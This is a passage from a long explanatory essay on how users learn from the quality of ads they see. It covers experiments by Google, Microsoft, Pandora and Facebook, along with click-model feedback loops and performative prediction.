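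The post-period is the same as the second phase of the priming experiment, except that the treatment can be any change Google is considering instead of a deliberately degraded system. Its drawback is that the researchers cannot measure users' learning until the treatment ends, which can take several months.

So they added a second experiment with system B, drawing a new random set of cookies every day from a large pool that got system A on nearly all other days. Each day, two groups of people saw ads from system B, one after months of B and the other after months of A. Google called this the *cookie cookie-day* comparison, and it let the researchers watch users learn while the experiment was still running.

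The arithmetic is easier to follow with the stricter threshold. In the table, A is the old threshold and B is the new one. Users in the long-running group have fully adjusted.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Difference in click yield | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | B today, B before: 0.101 | A today, A before: 0.100 | +0.001 | Direct effect plus learning |
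| Post-period | A today, B before: 0.103 | A today, A before: 0.100 | +0.003 | Learning |
| Cookie cookie-day | B today, B before: 0.101 | B today, A before: 0.098 | +0.003 | Learning |
| Cookie-day against control | B today, A before: 0.098 | A today, A before: 0.100 | −0.002 | Direct effect |

The last two rows add up exactly to the first. In the notation of the 2012 model,

Y(θ_B, ḡ_B) − Y(θ_A, ḡ_A) = [Y(θ_B, ḡ_B) − Y(θ_B, ḡ_A)] + [Y(θ_B, ḡ_A) − Y(θ_A, ḡ_A)]

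which is true however large the change is. The post-period measures learning under system A instead, so it gives the same answer only if expectations matter equally under both systems. That could fail. If B shows hardly any ads, for example, a user's greater willingness to click has little to act on while B is running.

Members of the daily group may have seen B on a few earlier days, which would slightly bias the comparison. If B accounted for 1% of their pages, their expectations would have moved about 1% of the way, and the comparison would miss about 1% of the learning. This error is much smaller than the errors from lost cookies.

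### What Google found

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked clicks under ten different changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, upwards or downwards depending on the average quality of the ads they were seeing. An exponential curve fitted the movement reasonably well:

learned change after time t = α(1 − e^(−βt))

Here α is the eventual change and β is the speed of learning. The value of α differed across the ten system changes, but the same β worked for all of them. Researchers who know β from earlier studies can therefore estimate α before users finish learning, but scaling up an early measurement also scales up its noise. If a study stops when users have made half the adjustment, the researchers have to double the measured change, which doubles the noise too.

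Frequent searchers dominate the curves, which describe whole groups, so a curve could look nearly flat even if people who rarely search had barely begun to adjust.

The quality of past ads drove both blindness and sightedness. According to *Focus on the Long-Term*, two aspects of quality mattered. One was how relevant the ads were, and the other was the quality of the *landing page*, the page a user reaches after clicking. The researchers used these findings to predict learning from measurements they could make in a short test. In its simplest form, such a model is

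α ≈ k₁ × (change in ad relevance) + k₂ × (change in landing-page quality)

and the long-term effect on clicks is the immediate effect plus α. The past studies supply the values of k₁ and k₂.

Each study usually took about three months and contributed a single data point, so Google had very little data. Several studies also tested similar changes. A model can look more accurate than it is if researchers fit it on one study and test it on a near copy, so they had to keep similar studies together when dividing the data between fitting and testing. They also favoured simple models that people could interpret. The predictions worked for a fairly broad class of changes to ad selection, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict.

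Hohnhold and colleagues called the long-term effects "relatively small" in general but strong on smartphones. Google experimented with the number of mobile ads in 2013 and eventually cut the mobile ad load by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues reported that the cut benefited both users and the business. In 2011, Google had also changed its auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. The researchers say the long-term studies were crucial in both motivating and evaluating that change.

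The company's decision to show half as many ads is fairly strong evidence that it believed the measurements, since removing ads normally lowers revenue in a short test. It is weaker evidence about the size of the learning effect, because phones, users and advertisers all changed during those two years, and some benefits of a less crowded page don't come from users' expectations.

Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that the results came from some peculiarity of long-lived cookies, because ad quality predicted the effects and there is no obvious reason for it to predict a cookie problem. They also ran negative controls and found that larger treatments had larger effects. These checks make a general fault in the setup unlikely. They are weaker evidence against bias from users leaving, because bad ads could both drive some users away and make those who stay less likely to click, in which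 case ad quality would predict the bias too.

### How far this supports the 2012 model

Google's results support the basic mechanism that Bottou and colleagues assumed. People who had previously seen different ads clicked at different rates on ads from the same system, better ads led to more clicks, and each group approached a new equilibrium. The fading-memory rule also predicts the exponential curve for a user who sees pages at a steady rate. Closing 2% of the gap per page corresponds to a β of about 0.0202 per page.

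But α measures the whole learned change in clicks, whatever users learned, so it is not the same as ∂Y/∂ḡ. Someone who has seen months of crowded pages may have learned to scroll past the top of the page, which would lower their clicks even if they thought the ads were perfectly relevant. The ten changes altered both the number of ads and their ranking, so this habit could be part of the measured effect. In the prediction model, k₁ is the closest thing to ∂Y/∂ḡ because it gives the learned change in clicks per unit of relevance.

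The 2012 model has a single relevance score and no landing-page term. Suppose k₁ is 0.06 and k₂ is 0.04, and a change lets in attractive but misleading ads that raise judged relevance by 0.05 and lower landing-page quality by 0.10. The publisher would predict a learned gain of 0.003 clicks per page using relevance alone, but a loss of 0.001 using both terms. These numbers are invented, but Google's finding that landing pages matter suggests that misleading ads are a real problem.

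Google's results are averages over groups of users, so they can't be used to test the assumption that all users respond alike. The experiments also assign users rather than advertisers to groups, and Hohnhold and colleagues note that such a design can't capture how advertisers react.

A publisher deciding on one change may not need much of this, because it can run the cookie cookie-day comparison on that change and measure α directly, without defining anticipated relevance. It needs a slope like ∂Y/∂ḡ, or a prediction model like Google's, when it wants to judge many changes without spending three months on each.

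The trade site PPC Land reported on a later Google Research auction model in which a user's click rate changes with the ads they see. The research cites the Google study's results as its empirical support and does not provide a new measurement.

### Microsoft's cheaper alternative

Few companies can afford Google's design for every experiment. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, proposed a method for Microsoft that needs only an ordinary A/B test with fixed groups. It uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed over time:

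δ̂_t = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T_t and C_t are the treatment and control groups' averages in period t, and δ̂_t is the estimated learning since the first period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a rise in shopping before Christmas, cancels out.

With the stricter threshold, the effect went from −0.0012 in the first half of the 70-page test to −0.0001 in the second, so the method would estimate learning at 0.0011. This correctly shows that users are reacting, but it is little more than a third of the eventual 0.003, because users had already begun to adjust in the first half and hadn't finished in the second. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend running the test longer when the method detects learning, or fitting a curve to a series of such estimates and extrapolating it.

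The method needs fewer users because it puts them all in two groups. Sadeghi and colleagues compared it with a version of Google's design in which a fresh group joins the treatment in each period and stays there. If there are k groups of equal size, n users in total, a variance σ² for each user in each period and a correlation ρ between a user's behaviour in two periods, the variances of the estimates are

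Google's design: 2kσ²/n

Difference-in-differences: 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n

With 15 groups and ρ = 0.5, the first is 7.5 times the second. In a simulated 14-day experiment where the true learning rate was 0.333, difference-in-differences gave an estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. The other design gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be of much use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, which returned its daily cookies to the control pool and drew new ones the next day, so it didn't need to divide its users into 15 equal parts.

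The two companies disagree more fundamentally about whether difference-in-differences measures learning reliably. The method treats any change in the effect of B as learning, so if B works better at weekends than on weekdays, or in December than in November, the estimate includes that difference. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this but say that such interactions with time are rarely large enough to matter. Hohnhold and colleagues abandoned this kind of analysis because small changes in the immediate effect obscured the learning.

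Both may be right about their own data. Microsoft's examples involve large changes over a few days. In one, the news site msn.com replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people had clicked because they were confused and stopped once they understood what the button did. The method detected the change with a p-value of 0.0083. With search ads, the effect is much smaller and develops over months, which leaves much more time for the ads' immediate effect to drift.

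A changing effect can be hard to interpret, as another Microsoft example shows. After an application update, about 300,000 users in the treatment group saw a special page describing what was new, while a similar number in the control group saw the regular page with a small notification. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in the treatment group over the first three days, but only 1.2% lower by the third week. Sadeghi and colleagues count this as user learning. But the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated application, and both groups saw the same thing after that, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

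For search ads, difference-in-differences looks most useful as a low-effort first check. A publisher could use it to find the changes that users may be reacting to, then run the cookie cookie-day comparison only on those.

### Newer experiments and personalised ads

Other companies have studied the problem in different settings. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, designed experiments to test how members' behaviour changes over time when the feed carries different ads. Because the feed mixes ads with updates from a member's own network, LinkedIn was also concerned about whether people would keep engaging with the rest of it. In the app-store experiment described earlier, engagement got worse over time, but willingness to click on ads did not. No other search engine appears to have published a measurement comparable to Google's of how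 past ads change users' clicks.

Google still keeps users in fixed groups to measure learning. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), it ran an experiment in which users stayed in the same group for 78 days. The experiment counted someone as a different user if they logged in, logged out or reset their cookie, so Google repeated the analysis using only cookies and accounts older than the experiment. The experiment was about news, so its results can't confirm anything about ads, but cookie resets were still a concern ten years after the original study.

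Personalisation creates a harder problem for all of these designs. They give two groups the same system and attribute any difference in clicks to what users have learned. But a personalised system chooses ads based on each person's past clicks, and someone who has spent months seeing weak ads may have clicked so rarely that the system has little data on their tastes. In the second phase of a priming experiment, this person would get worse ads than someone from the control group, even though both are using the same system. Part of the difference in clicks would then be due to the ads shown in that phase.

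The feedback gain κ from the previous section appears here as a measurement error. Cookie-cookie-day studies on one of Google's ad recommendation systems showed this error by measuring learning with personalisation on and then with it off. The two results differed, and the difference was larger when the system's information about the two groups had diverged further.

The most direct remedy is to switch personalisation off during the measurement. Users still spend months learning from personalised ads, and then the system briefly ignores their histories when choosing which ads to show them. The publisher could also give an extra group the new system but personalise that group's ads using only data from before the experiment. This works if people's tastes stay much the same, and it becomes less reliable as the experiment gets longer.

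The publisher can also personalise ads for clusters of similar people, each containing both treated and control users. Everyone in a cluster gets ads based on the same pooled history, so each person's own treatment has little influence on the ads they see. Larger clusters reduce the error more but make the ads less personal. Users may also learn to expect something different from cluster-based ads than they would from the publisher's normal system, so interpreting the results requires assuming that the measured learning would have been the same with individual personalisation.

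## Effects of ads on whether users return

Some people who dislike the ads use the search engine less or stop using it. The 2012 model explicitly excludes them, even though click yield can rise simply because they have left.

Suppose 60% of users have a click yield of 0.12, the other 40% have a click yield of 0.05, and everyone views one page. The average is 0.092. Then weak ads drive away half of the less responsive group. Of every 100 original users, 80 remain, and the click yield becomes

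(60 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.05) / 80 = 0.1025

The click yield has risen by 11%, but total clicks have fallen by about 11%, from 9.2 to 8.2.

A publisher could easily mistake this for good news about users' expectations. If ∂Y/∂ḡ is 0.06, as in the earlier examples, an extra 0.0105 clicks per page would suggest that anticipated relevance had risen by 0.175. But nobody who stayed has changed at all. The formula for a change in click yield needs an extra term to allow for this:

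dY = Σ p_k dY_k + Σ Y_k dp_k

The sum with dY_k measures changes in how individuals click, which the model describes. The whole increase here comes from the sum with dp_k, which measures changes in who is searching.

Total clicks C also depend on the number of pages viewed, N. For small changes,

dC/C = dN/N + dY/Y

The stricter threshold in the earlier example raised the click yield by 1% in the long run. If it also led people to view 1% fewer pages, the publisher would gain nothing.

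Users who leave are also hard to bring back. They see no more ads, so they expect the same relevance as before, no matter how much the ads improve.

### More ads, less listening

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora kept each listener on one advertising schedule. Nine groups got three, four or six breaks per hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break, and a larger control group got the usual schedule. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the actual averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads per hour.

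In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.08%, give or take 0.23. The group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and an experiment lasting a month or two would have measured about a third of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening also took more than a year to settle.

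Goli and colleagues split the lost listening into three parts. About 40% came from people who didn't listen at all in the final month, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and only 18% from people who listened for less time on the days they did listen. They suggest that once someone has started listening, something other than ads, such as the length of their commute, often determines when they stop.

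This split has the same selection problem as click yield. If the people who most dislike ads leave early, those who remain will seem more tolerant than the original audience. Goli and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different sample and method and got nearly the same split, but they don't claim to have ruled the problem out.

Departures caused by ads are also hard to see among all the others. Only 14.1 million of the 34.4 million listeners in the analysis were still active in the final month, and one more ad per hour raised the share who had gone by just 0.34 percentage points. (It also raised the share paying for the ad-free version by 0.14 points, so some people found another way to avoid the ads.)

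Pandora would have greatly overestimated how much ads reduce listening if it had relied on ordinary logs. Within the control group alone, an extra ad per hour was associated with 3.5% less listening, and the figure rose to 6.3% after the researchers controlled for age, location and past listening. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad, so heavy listeners run out of ads and hear fewer per hour. This makes ads appear to deter listening more than they do.

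The Pandora experiment provides little evidence about anticipated relevance, because it changed how many ads people heard, not how well the ads suited them. Listeners with six one-ad breaks per hour and listeners with three two-ad breaks heard similar numbers of ads and listened for almost exactly the same time. They seem to have considered the number of ads when deciding how long to listen. The experiment does show that people can take a year to react fully to a change in advertising, much longer than the few weeks Bottou and colleagues had in mind.

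### More prominent ads, more searching

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, found the opposite on a large US search engine. Their experiment is closer to the examples used so far because it changed the mainline threshold. For two months in 2017, half of 3.3 million users got the usual threshold and half got a higher one. The higher threshold moved weaker ads from the mainline to the right-hand column, so the ordinary results moved up. On their first search, users saw an average of 1.00 mainline ads with the usual threshold and 0.83 with the higher one.

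People shown the more prominent ads searched 2.47% more, but that figure depends on a few very heavy users. The average user made 9.3 searches, with a standard deviation of 321.5, and one identifier, which probably wasn't a person, made 200,160. Leaving out the top 0.05% of users reduces the difference to 0.55%. On the trimmed data, Sahni and Zhang rejected the hypothesis that prominent ads reduced searching (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test). This is reasonable evidence that these ads didn't drive people away, but weaker evidence that they attracted many.

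More searching could also be a bad sign, because people may have to search again if ads push useful results down the page. Sahni and Zhang had two replies to this. First, the difference continued after the experiment ended, when both groups had the same threshold and their pages were equally crowded. Second, people who had previously used the search engine to look for one of its competitors could presumably switch more easily, so they should have been the first to leave if the ads were making searches harder. Instead, their searches rose by about 2.5%, while everyone else's barely changed. But this group was only 1.5% of users, so the result is weak evidence about users in general.

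Their explanation is that each results page changes what a user believes about the search engine, and that useful ads make the user more likely to come back. They grouped users by the first query they typed in the experiment and found 359 queries for which the more prominent ads clearly gained clicks. Users who started with one of these queries searched about 4% to 5% more, and almost all of the increase came after the first day, which fits the explanation. Users who started with one of the other 12,717 queries showed no detectable increase.

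Ads may be useful partly because ordinary search results are slow to pick up new websites. Search engines use links from other sites to judge quality, and a new site has few of them, but it can buy an ad on its first day. When ads were more prominent, the newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic.

This experiment is the most directly relevant in this section to anticipated relevance, because past ads appear to have changed what people expected. But it measured whether people returned, not whether they clicked more readily on a given ad. People's expectations were also about the whole page, including the ordinary results that the ads displaced.

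This result also seems to conflict with the model. A looser threshold lets in ads with lower scores, so the average relevance of the ads shown probably fell, yet people came back more. The treatment of pages without ads, discussed earlier, may explain this. With the stricter threshold, 69% of first searches had no mainline ads, compared with 61% under the usual one. If a page without a useful ad slightly disappoints people, adding some merely decent ads could raise their expectations. Sahni and Zhang had no relevance ratings from human judges, so they couldn't test this.

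Their sample also underrepresents regular users, meaning anyone who had used the search engine in the two weeks before the experiment began. The median user made only two or three searches. Many users in the sample would have had no settled expectation of the ads, and the heavy searchers who dominate the click yield were mostly missing.

But even the smaller estimate matters to a publisher considering a stricter threshold. If the 0.55% difference applied to the earlier example, it would remove about half of the 1% long-run gain in clicks, and the 2.47% difference would turn the gain into a loss of about 1.4%.

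### Comparing ads with no ads

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of newsfeed ads since 2013. It assigns people to a group when they join, and they stay in that group as long as they use the service. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses this random assignment to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

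In a 2022 survey, 53,083 people in 13 countries were each offered a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month. They knew that some of those who accepted would get a real offer. The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to deactivate, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant.

The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $3.18, or 10%. That rules out ads ruining Facebook for the typical user, but not effects of 1% or 2%, which would be large compared with the changes in clicks that search companies worry about.

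A survey of current users can't reach people whom ads have driven away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this indirectly by comparing how long respondents with and without ads had been on Facebook. The median was more than 11 years in both groups and 11 days longer in the group with ads, so there is no sign that users left in large numbers. In the online appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 4.7% of people without ads who saw the survey invitation responded, compared with 3.7% of those with ads. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences didn't change the main result.

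The behavioural results differed from the survey results. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. A footnote in the 2025 manuscript implies the opposite, that removing ads reduces time spent, so the direction of the effect needs some caution. Ads could reduce time on Facebook without annoying people, since someone who clicks on a good ad might spend the next ten minutes in an online shop instead.

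In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, the writer Gwern Branwen reported a loss of similar size on his personal website. From January to October 2017, the site showed a banner ad only in randomly chosen two-day blocks. He randomised days instead of visitors because a reader who dislikes the ads may also not share the page, and a test that compared individual visitors would miss the resulting loss of visits from other people.

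After a few months, he noticed a flaw in the test. Each visitor's browser used its own local date to decide whether to show the ad, so visitors in other time zones could see ads on days meant to be ad-free. Those days still had about a tenth of the normal number of ad displays. Simply comparing the two kinds of day would therefore have understated the effect, so he used the share of page views that carried ads. He estimated that the ads had reduced his traffic by 9.7%. About 60% of his visitors used ad blockers, and he estimated that the reduction would have been 14% if everyone had seen the ads.

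Branwen removed the ads because the estimated loss exceeded the 3% or so that he had decided beforehand to accept in return for the roughly $30 a month they earned. The result is weaker evidence about ads in general, because it comes from one site with 144 two-day blocks, and traffic could jump whenever somebody shared a link. His 95% interval for the larger figure, 13% to 16%, looks very narrow for such data.

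The design also can't measure slow learning, for the same reason that Bing's page-by-page test couldn't. A reader who has gradually come to avoid the site will stay away on days with ads and days without them. Whatever Branwen measured must have happened mostly within a few days, so it is surprising that his estimate is so much larger than Pandora's effect after 21 months.

He argued that his result agrees with other research, and listed studies that he thought pointed to losses of around 10% to 15%. Many of those figures are his own extrapolations. For Pandora, he multiplied the 2% loss per ad by the usual 3.6 ads per hour to get 7.5%, but no group in that experiment heard fewer than 2.7 ads per hour on average. Other studies on his list compare people who chose to install ad blockers with people who didn't. In one, by the browser maker Mozilla, people who installed ad blockers spent 28%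 more time browsing. Such comparisons deserve little weight, given how much estimates from Pandora's logs overstated the effect of ads.

Branwen's largest figure is for Google, where he estimated that halving the mobile ad load had led to 50% to 70% more searches. He reasoned that Google would otherwise have lost revenue, though he quotes its researchers as saying that they had measured no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. But his estimate combines the 50% cut in ad load, which came from a series of changes, with the rise in click rates from only one of them. The true rise in clicks per ad may have been much larger, in which case searches needn't have grown nearly as much.

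### Why the results conflict

One plausible explanation for these results is that people put up with relevant ads and resent the rest. That would explain why search ads did better than radio ads, since people searching have just said what they want. It also fits the finding that searching increased only where the prominent ads gained clicks. But none of these experiments tested relevance separately by changing it while keeping the number of ads the same. Pandora changed the number, Facebook and Branwen removed ads altogether, and the search engine changed which ads were prominent and what they displaced.

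The ads also differ in how easily people can ignore them. A listener has to wait for an audio ad to finish, while a searcher can skip to the ordinary results. This probably explains part of the gap between Pandora and the search engine, but it can't be the full explanation, because visitors could also scroll past Branwen's banner, and his estimated loss was the largest of the four. People in the app-store experiment described at the start were also searching for something, and extra ads still lowered their engagement.

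However, the app store went from one ad per search to six, while the search engine added about one mainline ad for every six searches. The results could both be right if the first few ads help people find things and later ones make it harder. A publisher would then need to know how many ads it already shows before applying either result to its own system. On Pandora, where ads don't help anyone find music, each additional ad had about the same negative effect across the whole range tested.

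What people say about ads is a poor guide to what they do. Sahni and Zhang cite a survey in which 76% of US adults called search ads annoying and 33% called them helpful, so some people must have chosen both. In one experiment on Facebook, survey answers and behaviour differed. A user who values Facebook mainly for keeping in touch with friends may want the same payment to give it up for a month whether or not it shows ads, but still close the app a little sooner when it does. A publisher needs behavioural data to predict clicks. Survey answers are better suited to the question Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked, whether ads leave users worse off.

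How easily people can leave seems to affect the size of their response to ads more than its direction. In Sahni and Zhang's study, users who were likely to switch reacted more strongly than others, but by searching more. On Pandora, listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond to extra ads by paying for the ad-free version, while younger listeners were more likely to leave. Facebook users can't easily take their friends with them to another site, which may be one reason so few seem to have left over the ads.

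For the 2012 model, Pandora's results are therefore mainly evidence about annoyance, and Branwen's probably are too. Facebook's results combine the effects of annoyance, usefulness and time spent on advertisers' sites. Only Sahni and Zhang's results give much reason to think that the usefulness of past ads affects whether people return, and they come from a two-month test on mostly occasional users. To add departures to the model, a publisher would need to randomise the number of ads and their relevance separately, then count searches and clicks for everyone it originally assigned. If its users learn as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, the experiment would have to run for more than a year.

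## Retraining on clicks the system has altered

During a year-long experiment, a publisher would retrain its click model many times, and each new version would learn from clicks that earlier versions helped to produce. The version in use determines which ads appear, so only those ads can collect clicks. It also affects how users click on the ads they see, immediately by setting each ad's position and gradually by changing what users expect.

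### How a good ad disappears

Bottou's "cheap diamonds" example shows that a system can lose a good ad even if users never change. In the full version, half the traffic searches for "cheap diamonds" and half for "google". Three ads compete for one place on the page and all bid $1, so the system simply shows the ad with the highest estimated click probability. The true probabilities are:

| Query | "Cheap jewelry" | "Cheap automobiles" | "Engagement rings" |
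|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap diamonds" | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| "google" | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Bottou starts by picking ads at random. Users click an ad on 6% of the pages for "cheap diamonds" and 2% of those for "google", an average of 4%.

He then trains a click model on these data. Its only input is whether the ad and the query share a word. The jewelry and automobiles ads share "cheap" with the diamonds query, and users click on those two pairings 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.75% for the other four. The model therefore gives all the diamonds traffic to jewelry and automobiles, and the overall click rate falls to 3.25%, which is worse than choosing at random and well below the 5.5% that the best ads would get. The rings ad gets none of this traffic because the model groups it with three pairings for "google" that hardly anyone clicks.

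Next, the system retrains on the clicks from its own pages. The estimate for pairings with a shared word stays at 4.5%. The other estimate drops from 3.75% to 2%, because the rings ad no longer appears for "cheap diamonds" and so no longer raises the average.

Retraining has made the model less accurate, even though its measured accuracy has improved. On the random data, the first model's estimates of the true probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 2.9 percentage points. The retrained model's error is 1.8 points on the new data but 3.2 across all six pairings.

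Ordinary engineering won't bring the rings ad back. An engineer who added an input for this ad on diamonds searches would see no benefit, because the new data contain no pages with that combination. An input that separates jewelry from automobiles would raise the click rate to 4.5%, but by removing yet another ad. To get the rings ad shown again, its advertiser would need to bid more than $1.20 after the first round of training and more than $2.25 after the second.

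Bottou calls this a black hole. Established ads can fall into it, for example when a competitor spends extra money to displace them. New ads can start out in it, because the system has no clicks showing that they are good.

### What exploration repairs

His remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes showing ads the system would not normally show. Suppose it picks an ad at random on 10% of pages. The rings ad then appears for "cheap diamonds" on one page in 60. After 60,000 pages, it has been shown about 1,000 times and clicked about 90 times, which is enough to show that its click rate is above 4.5%.

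The crude model still can't use this information. Its estimate for all pairings without a shared word rises only from 2% to about 2.2%, so the rings ad stays hidden on the other 90% of pages. But if an engineer now adds an input for the rings ad, measured accuracy improves, which is a reason to keep the input. The click rate then rises to 5.35% with exploration still running. Stopping exploration would add 0.15 percentage points but risk losing the next good ad in the same way.

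Random exploration does unusually little harm here because there are only three ads. A search engine has billions, most of them useless for any given query, so it shouldn't choose at random from all of them. Small random changes to scores or reserves, like those in the Bing experiment, mostly bring in ads that nearly qualified, but an ad with a badly underestimated score may still never appear.

Exploring page by page also measures only how people click with their current expectations. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan avoided this limitation when they deployed a system in their app store that chose the number of ads for 90% of users. They split the other 10% into six groups, each of which always saw the same number of ads per search, from one to six. They kept the groups fixed because the number of ads can affect how people use the store later. Over 22 days, the adaptive system earned about as much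 per user as always showing five ads, with about 3% more app installs. That was a short time for users to learn much, but a publisher could keep such groups running for longer.

Selection can also make scores less accurate for the ads that do appear. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft Ads, using a score that estimates the probability that an ad meets a relevance standard. They could check the score even for ads that nobody saw, because it predicts judged relevance, not clicks. When the model produced the scores, they differed from the actual rates of meeting the standard by less than 2 percentage points on average. Just before the auction, after filters had removed some of the ads, the difference was about 8 points. The same model produced all the scores, but the ads that got through the filters met the standard about 7 points less often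 than other ads with similar scores.

Correcting the scores just before the auction reduced the error to between 2 and 3 points. In a 20-day live test in two regions, click-through rates rose by 1% and 2%, with fewer ads and no significant change in revenue. This is good evidence that the correction works in the short term, but the test randomised search requests instead of users, so it could not show whether better ads also made people more willing to click later. Somani and colleagues recommend refitting the correction periodically, because it changes which ads get through.

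Bidding software can develop a similar problem if it bids more for clicks that seem likely to lead to a sale, and so wins more of them. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) warns that if the software calculates its average sales rate only from auctions it has won, the average will keep drifting upwards.

### How distrust changes the ads

Bottou and colleagues assumed that users' expectations don't affect which ads they see, which is reasonable if the click model stays fixed. Retraining breaks this assumption because when users expect less from ads, they click less, the next model gives lower estimates, and the auction chooses different ads. The feedback gain κ, the change in delivered relevance per unit change in anticipated relevance, is no longer zero.

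It could be negative. Suppose that every ad bids $1 and that the relevance of the available ads is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users expect a relevance of 0.7, and they click on an ad with probability 0.1 times its relevance. With a reserve of 0.04, only ads with a relevance of at least 0.4 appear, and their average relevance is 0.7, as users expect.

Then a wave of spam lowers users' expectations to 0.5 and makes them 20% less likely to click on any ad. After the publisher removes the spam and retrains the model, an ad needs a relevance of 0.5 to clear the same reserve, and average relevance rises to 0.75. Expectations fell by 0.2 and relevance rose by 0.05, so κ is about −0.25. Users now see fewer but more relevant ads, which helps restore their trust.

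When bids differ, the same reserve can have the opposite effect. In the diamond auction at the start, the three rank-scores were 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, and the mainline reserve was 0.06. If users become 30% less willing to click, retraining lowers the scores to 0.07, 0.056 and 0.028. Advertiser B's score is then below the reserve, so its ad drops out of the mainline, even though users had been more likely to click on it (8%) than on A's ad (5%). If those click probabilities reflect relevance, distrust has made the mainline less relevant, and κ is positive.

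Distrust also gives the publisher fewer clicks to learn from. To distinguish an ad with a 9% click rate from one with 7%, at the usual level of statistical confidence, the system has to show each about 1,500 times. If users become half as likely to click, it has to show each about 3,100 times. The system then takes longer to find the better ad and shows more weak ones in the meantime, which again makes κ positive.

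If the publisher lowers its reserves in proportion to the fall in clicks, the same ads qualify as before, and the reserve no longer contributes to κ. The publisher could also set a separate threshold based on ratings from human judges, which don't fall just because users have stopped clicking.

Retraining also complicates the model because most click models pool data from many people. One person's distrust hardly changes the ads, but a general loss of trust changes the ads everyone sees, including people who still trust them. The relevance delivered to user k therefore depends on all users' expectations, and the condition ḡ_k = G_k(θ, ḡ_k) is no longer enough because it includes only user k's. Small experiments would miss most of this effect. If a publisher primes 1% of its users with bad ads and trains one model on everybody's clicks, that model will barely change.

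No published experiment appears to have measured κ for a search engine. Google's measurements of learning changed when it switched personalisation off, which suggests that κ is not zero in at least one system but doesn't establish its size.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every model. Here, retraining means repeatedly choosing the model with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on the data that the previous model produced:

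θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t)

Suppose an ad's click rate is 0.05 plus half the predicted rate, because a higher prediction gives it a more prominent place. If the first model predicts 0.06, the click rate is 0.08. The next model predicts 0.08, and the click rate is 0.09. After another round of retraining it is 0.095, and it keeps approaching 0.10. At 0.10, the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. Until then, every model underestimates the click rate, and the publisher might think that users are starting to like the ad more.

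One half is probably too strong for a real ad, but placement can have a substantial effect. *Performative Power* (2022) uses earlier research on search ads to estimate that moving an ad from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase.

The prediction of 0.10 is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other prediction would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. The two often differ. With squared error as the loss, the stable prediction has an average loss of 0.09. Predicting 0 is optimal, with an average loss of 0.05, because it reduces the click rate to 0.05 and rare clicks are easier to predict. But this halves the ad's clicks, which the publisher wouldn't want.

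In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the optimal model exaggerates instead. The example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads shifts towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts a 63% chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 70%, which moves the true chance only to 65%. Its loss is still slightly lower, because the higher chance of heads makes the coin more predictable.

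A system can also be stable without working well. Bottou's retrained click model is stable because its estimates of 4.5% and 2% lead to the same ads, which lead to the same estimates, so the click rate stays at 3.25% indefinitely.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error and a single prediction, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the click example ε is 0.5, and the distance halves each round.

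If the click rate were instead 0.05 plus 1.5 times the prediction, repeated retraining would raise a starting prediction of 0.06 to 0.14, 0.26 and 0.44, and the predictions would keep growing until the rule gave a click rate above 1, which is impossible. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the model only weakly influences the data.

### Reserves can prevent retraining from settling

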